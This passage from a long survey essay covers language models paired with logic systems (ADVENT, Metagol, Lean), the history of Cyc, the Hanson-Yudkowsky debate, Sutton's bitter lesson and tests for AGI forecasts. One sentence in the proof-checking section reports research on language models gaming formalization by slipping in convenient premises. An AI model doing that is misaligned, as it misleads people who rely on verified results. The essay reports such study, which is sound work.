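Yu and colleagues built ADVENT to get missing concepts from a language model. Their test was the nine kinds of poker hand, disguised as trains, that had defeated Aleph when the cards had no fixed order. To define a pair, Aleph had to say that two different cards have the same rank, and it could not express "different". A language model supplied a new predicate, shown here in poker terms:

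`has_duplicate_rank(H) if card(H, C1), card(H, C2), C1 ≠ C2, rank(C1, R), rank(C2, R)`

Aleph could then define a pair with a single condition. The researchers ran each of seven language models five times on every kind of hand, and counted a run as successful only if Aleph found the correct rule.

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Aleph alone | 0% |
| Aleph with predicates from a language model | 58% |
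| The same, after the model criticised its own predicates | 73% |
| The same, with Prolog's test results instead of self-criticism | 80% |
| With Prolog's results, but no predicates saved from earlier hands | 67% |

The language model made the largest difference, because without it Aleph learned nothing. Prolog then gave the model the exact trains each predicate picked out. In one run, the model first guessed that a pair meant cards of the same suit. Prolog's results showed that this rule also fitted negative examples, and the model then found the repeated rank.

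Saved predicates helped with complicated hands. Success on the royal flush rose from 34% to 63% when the model could reuse predicates it had invented for simpler hands. Success on the ordinary flush fell from 100% to 91%, perhaps because the extra predicates were a distraction. Every version used Aleph for the final rules, so the experiment does not show how well the language models would have done alone.

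The invented predicates also had readable names, unlike Metagol's `grandparent_1`. In *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) used language models to suggest better names for arbitrarily labelled predicates, with promising results on a few hand-written examples. McDermott's warning about suggestive names still applies, since a predicate called `has_duplicate_rank` could have a faulty definition. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that language models greatly improve the prospects for predicate invention, but that their proposals must be tested with logic and experiments.

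### From pictures to rules

Classical inductive logic programming could not start from photographs. *Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a multimodal model, a language model that also takes images as input, to describe the pictures as logical facts and suggest some rules. The system keeps only the form of each suggested rule and turns it into a metarule for Metagol. For instance, if the model wrongly suggests that dogs are blue, the system keeps the pattern "something is some colour", and Metagol may use it to find that cats are yellow.

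The researchers tested this on pictures of coloured shapes. Each class of pictures followed a hidden rule, such as that every picture contained a grey sphere and a red cube. The training pictures also had misleading patterns that were absent from the final test. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the full system classified 81.9% of the test pictures correctly. The model alone got 51.6%, and a version of the system without Metagol got 35.9%. A specialist program already trained on similar pictures scored 97.4%, so good perception still mattered more than the method of finding rules.

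The choice of logic program also mattered. When the researchers replaced Metagol with Popper, the score fell to 46.7%, probably because the forms of the model's suggested rules did less to limit Popper's search.

Logic added much less on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that the researchers presented as grids of numbers. GPT-4o solved 5.25% directly, 9.25% with the researchers' sequence of prompts and 10.25% when they added Metagol. Adding Metagol raised the total by four puzzles out of 400, and the gains for the other two models were similarly small.

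In a third test, GPT-4o had to work out a user's taste from pictures the user liked and disliked. With five of each, human judges rated 63% of the full system's rules completely correct, compared with 34% without Metagol. When GPT-4o worked directly, adding disliked pictures to the liked ones lowered its rate from 38% to 14%. Metagol rejects any rule that covers a negative example, so it can make better use of the disliked pictures.

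### Why mathematics suits a proof checker

The strongest practical case for explicit logic comes from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a long-standing problem about how waves behave, and OpenAI published a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. A proof in Lean starts from definitions and theorems that Lean has already checked, and a small program called the kernel verifies that every new step follows. The kernel applies the same checks whether a person or a language model wrote the proof, and regardless of how many failed attempts came before it.

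People still have to confirm that the theorem in Lean is the one they meant to prove. This is much less work than checking the whole proof, because they only need to read the statement and the definitions it depends on. Mathematicians have also had a long time to make those definitions precise, and they mostly agree on the axioms. Pan and colleagues note that mathematical problems are often easier to translate into formal language than other reasoning problems, which can require more knowledge of the world.

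A mathematical proof in Lean normally adds no new axioms, so anyone can check whether the author has slipped one in. For an everyday argument, somebody has to add premises such as "people smile when something makes them happy", which Lean accepts as axioms without proof. If a language model invents a convenient premise, Lean's kernel will still correctly verify everything that follows from it. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* therefore had to compare the axioms with the original text.

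Everyday rules have no equivalent of the kernel either. Cyc's staff had to judge whether each rule was true often enough to be a default, and sensible people may disagree about when a happy parent smiles. Many everyday conclusions also depend on probabilities, which a proof does not supply.

In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) tried to create checkable answers for uncertain questions. A language model wrote more than 10,000 short scenarios, such as a series of matches between athletes of unknown strength, and turned each one into a program that could calculate probabilities. The researchers then trained smaller models to reproduce the programs' results. The training brought the models' estimates closer to the calculated answers on new types of scenario, and closer to people's judgements. But the calculated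 answers are only as good as the assumptions in the programs, which a language model also wrote.

### Will better models make the logic unnecessary?

The main argument against these combinations is that a good enough language model can do the reasoning itself. GPT-4 already did better without a solver on PrOntoQA in 2023. In the poker experiment, two of the strongest models, GPT-5-Codex and GLM-5, gained little from Prolog's results because most of their first proposals were good.

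There is also evidence that language models can learn logical rules much as people do. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports that some models worked out such rules from examples as accurately as people did. The models' answers also matched people's at least as well as the predictions of the leading theories based on explicit symbols did. The models may still use some form of symbolic processing internally, but if they do, nobody had to program it.

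A solver can also help during training rather than when the model answers questions. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) uses one to reward a model for reasoning steps that add something new. A model trained this way might later need no solver, even though some of its skill came from training with one.

The argument is weaker for proof checking. As models improve, they can produce longer proofs that are harder for people to follow, so an independent check becomes more valuable. A second language model could look for errors, but it might miss the same ones as the first. Lean's kernel is small enough for experts to examine, and it applies the same rules to every proof.

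Better language models will probably make the solver unnecessary for most common-sense questions. Answering an everyday question usually takes a few short steps from the right premises, and the hard part is finding those premises. In Lenat and Marcus's proposal, Cyc would have supplied many of them. Nobody has published a test of how many of Cyc's 30 million assertions a current language model would get wrong or fail to use, so it is unclear how much Cyc could still add.

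## What does the record teach about claims to general intelligence?

Lenat's case for Cyc rested on four claims. Language models provide evidence on all four, and some of the claims have held up much better than others. He thought that intelligence needs very broad knowledge, and that people must enter this knowledge by hand before a machine can learn much for itself. He also thought that no unknown control structure is needed, and that neural networks would produce only a veneer of intelligence.

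### What became of Lenat's claims

The claim to breadth has the best support. Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that people handle unfamiliar problems by drawing on general knowledge and on analogies with distant subjects. One of their examples was asking whether vaccination has a military counterpart. Language models have learned from text on almost every subject, and a single model can write code, discuss a diagnosis and translate a poem.

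Lenat had come to this view because AM and Eurisko stopped making discoveries. Programs now make important ones. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November AI systems helped to produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. This fits Lenat's diagnosis but doesn't confirm it. Today's models are trained on a great deal of mathematics as well as other text, and they use far more computing power than AM did. Nobody has shown that common-sense knowledge helped. A fair test would be to train two models of the same size on equal amounts of text, one on mathematics only and one on everything, and compare what they discover.

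Entering knowledge by hand is not generally necessary, because language models learned to read without it. Lenat thought it was necessary because people don't write common sense down, but what they do write turned out to imply a lot of it. His weaker claim, that a program learns faster the more it already knows, still seems to hold. A language model trained on ordinary text can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which an untrained network of the same design cannot do.

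The claim about control structure, the part of a program that decides what to do next, is harder to judge. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that known methods would be enough if the program had the right knowledge. A language model does run on a simple procedure, which repeats the same calculation for every token, and most of the model's ability lies in its parameters. But those parameters hold ways of reasoning as well as facts, and researchers did not invent the transformer until 30 years after the claim. It is unclear how well a network design from 1987 would have done with the same text and computing power. The claim looks doubtful for Cyc itself, because its staff kept having to write new reasoners.

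The "veneer" claim was plausible for a long time. In a tribute after Lenat's death in 2023, Marcus made a similar claim, that language models sometimes give "an illusion of common sense", depending on their training data and the exact wording of a question. He expected that whenever developers fixed one silly mistake, others like it would turn up, and the car wash question of 2026 supported that prediction. But language models now produce major proofs that pass a proof checker, which a veneer would not do. The veneer claim was therefore wrong about what neural networks could do. Researchers still don't know whether it is right about how the networks do it, because they can trace only a small part of what happens inside a model.

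### Content or architecture?

In December 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether intelligence comes mainly from accumulated knowledge or from a system's general design. Yudkowsky had written that Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built, and that Lenat made it "before he started wasting his life on Cyc".

In *I Heart Cyc*, Hanson (2008) defended Lenat's theory that architecture is overrated and that AI programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. He accepted that Cyc held only a small fraction of common sense and that it offered little hope of human-level AI soon, but he said no other collection of such knowledge came close to it in size and scope. He argued that if knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects should want to import Cyc's.

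Yudkowsky replied that nearly everything in Cyc was "fake knowledge", and proposed renaming all its symbols as a test. He also compared Cyc with chimpanzees, which share about 95% of human DNA and have brains with much the same large-scale structure as ours. A trainer could teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "is capital of" and "France" in the right order, but nobody could explain to it that Paris is the capital of France. Yudkowsky considered a chimpanzee's brain far more sophisticated than Cyc, so he argued that storing the sentence in Cyc could hardly amount to knowing the fact. He added that Cyc had no probabilistic reasoning, no senses and no way to act.

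Hanson thought the renaming test was bad, because replacing every word people hear and say with a random string would ruin their conversation too. As for chimpanzees, computers already did many things that nobody can train a chimpanzee to do. Hanson thought nobody knew whether answering encyclopedia questions was the best weak ability to develop first.

Much of the history of language models supports Hanson's view. Their developers got broad competence largely by training on vast amounts of human knowledge, and predicting text turned out to be an excellent ability to develop first. But Hanson also expected programs that could use Cyc to arrive well before programs that could use ordinary writing, and the opposite happened. Someone in the same discussion asked whether Yudkowsky really imagined an AI that would skip curated databases and go straight to Wikipedia, scanned books and the open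 web, which is roughly how developers trained language models.

Yudkowsky can therefore argue that a good way of learning mattered more than a ready-made store of facts. A chimpanzee with access to the whole internet would still not learn to read it. His other argument about knowledge has held up less well. In the same debate, he wrote that AI systems with different designs would find it very hard to share what they had learned, because each would in effect think in its own language. He expected developers to give each new program raw data and let it do its own learning.

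Companies train most large models from raw text, as Yudkowsky expected, but many developers adapt somebody else's trained parameters. He had allowed for that kind of exchange between systems of the same design, but he did not foresee that one model could write text for another to learn from, as GPT-3 did for the small model that West and colleagues trained. This works even between different designs because both models use human language.

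The success of language models can't settle Hanson and Yudkowsky's argument about Cyc, because developers changed the architecture and the amount of content together. They also used far more computing power, which neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky treated as the main issue.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and reward, thinks computing power is the main issue. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that could use more computation had beaten methods based on human knowledge by a large margin. He described a recurring pattern:

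1. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program.
2. This helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying.
3. Progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even get in the way.
4. A breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, which uses more computation for search or learning.

Sutton's examples include chess, where massive search beat the world champion in 1997, and Go, where search combined with learning did the same about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. The lesson is bitter because the researchers whose methods lost had wanted their own understanding to matter.

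Sutton's argument depends on computing getting cheaper much faster than people get quicker. If the cost of a calculation halves every two years, the same money buys 32 times as many calculations after ten years and about a million times as many after forty. Cyc's staff had better tools in 2023 than in 1984, but they still checked each axiom by hand. Cyc fits the first three steps of the argument well and language models fit the fourth, though Sutton doesn't include Cyc among his examples.

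Inductive logic programming is a more awkward case for Sutton's lesson, because it consists of search and learning, the two methods he recommends, but gains little from extra computation. With the earlier example's 160 possible conditions, raising the limit from three conditions per clause to four increases the number of possible bodies from 682,801 to about 27 million. A program that tested them all would need about 40 times as much computation to learn rules one condition longer. Systems such as Popper avoid most of this work, but they still scale poorly with larger vocabularies. The lesson therefore applies to methods that keep improving as computation increases, and it is hard to know in advance which methods will.

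The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that learning systems only move the human work somewhere else. People choose the training data, write the labels, and design image-recognition networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture. Even so, the networks lacked things that people know. One mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45-mph speed limit sign, although any driver knows that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. Brooks wanted researchers to count everything that goes into a solution, including human ingenuity.

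Brooks's accounting matters for language models because they also depend on human work. Suppose people write 1,000 tokens an hour and work 2,000 hours a year. A training set of 15 trillion tokens would then represent 7.5 million person-years of writing, several thousand times the labour that went into Cyc. The real figure is lower because training text contains copies and some machine-written material, but the estimate would have to be several thousand times too high for Cyc to have taken more work. However, people wrote the training text for each other, and developers could use it without paying anyone to translate it into logic.

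Language models are an imperfect example of Sutton's bitter lesson. Sutton wanted programs that can make discoveries as people do, rather than contain what people have discovered. A language model starts with a great deal of what people have discovered, but without their theory of how to organise it, such as Cyc's ontology and microtheories.

Another criticism is that some goals are hard to measure. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) points out that a company has to define good output, and measure what goes into it, before a program can learn to produce it. Common sense seemed to be a goal of this kind, since nobody could score it directly. Training language models to predict the next token avoided the problem, because prediction error is easy to measure. There may be no similarly measurable substitute for the goal of running a company well.

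### Five tests for a bold claim

Cyc's history suggests five questions for anyone who claims to have found a route to general intelligence. Have they set milestones with dates? Do they publish evaluations? Can outsiders use the system? Does it get the same results without its builders' help? Have they said what would persuade them to abandon the approach?

Davis explained why Cyc did so badly on the middle three. It had no particular task, so outsiders did not know what would be a fair test. People had written its assertions by hand, so nearly all were presumably true. The important question was how much was missing, but nobody has a complete list of common sense to compare it with. Cyc was also so hard to use that any evaluation would need Cycorp's cooperation. Davis proposed that four or five outside experts each spend several months over a couple of years evaluating it. When Cyc failed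 to reach a conclusion, they would find out whether it lacked the knowledge, used too weak a method, ran out of time or gave more weight to a wrong answer.

Cyc's makers said in 1985 what would count as failure, but they later changed how they saw the project. In 1993 Guha and Lenat described Cyc as "an engineering effort" rather than an experiment whose sole purpose was to test a hypothesis. Unlike an experiment, an engineering effort doesn't have to end with a result, because engineers can always add another assertion. Marcus, by contrast, called Cyc a groundbreaking experiment that "never fully gelled", and counted it as neither a success nor a failure.

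To score forecasts properly, readers need a probability for each prediction and a rival forecast of the same things. Hanson asked for both in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Disappointment in the Future*, which lists the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. Without them, readers have to guess how confident the forecaster was and whether anyone else would have done better.

The table applies the five tests to Cyc, inductive logic programming and two kinds of current forecast about artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI broadly means a machine that matches people across all intellectual work.

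| Test | Cyc | Inductive logic programming | Hassabis and Legg of Google DeepMind | Forecasting Research Institute panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated milestones | Yes, repeatedly postponed | Few | Yes | Yes, with probabilities |
| Public evaluation | Rare | Routine | Many tests of current models, but no agreed test for AGI | A vote by the panel on a written definition |
| Outside access | Partial, later withdrawn | Good for several systems and data sets | Released models only | Questions and forecasts are public |
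| Results without the builders | Few | Yes, though experts must prepare each problem | Yes, for released models | Anyone can score the forecasts |
| Condition for giving up | Stated in 1985, then dropped | Researchers weakened a conjecture that failed | The deadline, if they keep to it | The deadline for each question |

Inductive logic programming does well on the five tests partly because its researchers promised less. A claim that passes all five can still be false or too modest to matter, but either fault will be easier to detect.

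### Current forecasts

*'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in October that AGI was two to three years away. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed an "Einstein test" for it. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. This test is much clearer than most definitions of AGI. But far less text existed in 1911, so a system might fail because it had too little to learn from.

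Hassabis's predicted dates for AGI are getting earlier. In April he thought AGI very likely within five years, and in June he said three to five years, give or take a year, as 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports. This differs from Cyc, whose dates moved later, but forecasts can reverse direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* describes forecasters who expected AGI sooner in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and sooner again in early 2026.

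Shane Legg puts the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50%. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* explains that minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Full AGI would also match exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories, and Legg expects it three to six years after minimal AGI.

One common way to score a probability like this is to square the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so a lower score is better. Legg's 50% scores 0.5² = 0.25 whether or not minimal AGI arrives in time. Someone who said 80% would score 0.2² = 0.04 if it arrives in time and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. But people would first have to agree on whether minimal AGI had arrived.

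Claims to general intelligence may be untestable if they don't define the term. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was reasonable to feel "that we are now in the AGI era". He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that specialists in Australia disagreed. Without a definition, no experiment could prove either side wrong. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, notes that the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, also leaves AGI undefined when it predicts "AGI 2027", although it scores its other forecasts every year. Of last year's ten, it counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

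The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the most careful definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. For the panel, AGI is a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

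The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median date is 2047. Multiplying the experts' chances by the 80% chance that AGI arrives this century gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. These forecasts don't directly contradict Legg's, since a system could do what most people can and still fall well short of the best lawyers and engineers.

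The panel has underestimated the pace of progress on nearer-term questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), its first report, gave a median expert forecast of 60% that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, came about a year later. In the 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, 80% of the time, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes on this measure for Anthropic's Mythos model.

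Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern over 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders promised in six months took six to 18 months. He was not a neutral judge, since he had argued in 2025 for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he judged his own predictions too slow as well. Eighteen months is also a short period, and a good record of forecasting next year's test scores may be weak evidence about AGI.

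### Two easy mistakes

Bold forecasts about AI are not always wrong, despite Cyc's record, and many forecasts by sceptics of neural networks failed too. Lenat mocked the hope that a big enough network would succeed. In 2019, Brooks called ever-larger training runs unsustainable because only very large companies could afford them and chips were improving more slowly. He was right that the leading models would come from rich companies, but those companies went on to train far larger models, which kept getting better. To his credit, Brooks publishes a scorecard of his predictions, which have dates attached, most recently on 1 January 2026.

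Like Lenat, the sceptics often had good arguments. By 2016, when Google's AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best Go players, the big technology companies had "turned their backs on Lenat", according to the magazine profile *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016). The companies were right to bet on neural networks, but AlphaGo was poor evidence that networks would acquire common sense, because it had learned only to play Go.

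The opposite mistake is to assume that people who have succeeded once will be right about what comes next. Lenat's AM impressed many researchers and his Eurisko had some successes, but his next forecast was wrong by decades. DeepMind's work on AlphaGo is a reason to listen to Hassabis and Legg, but it does not make their dates correct. The same caution applies to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. VentureBeat notes that human researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results. Much of the work in the panel's definition, such as managing a hospital's budget or negotiating a contract, also has no equivalent of a proof checker.
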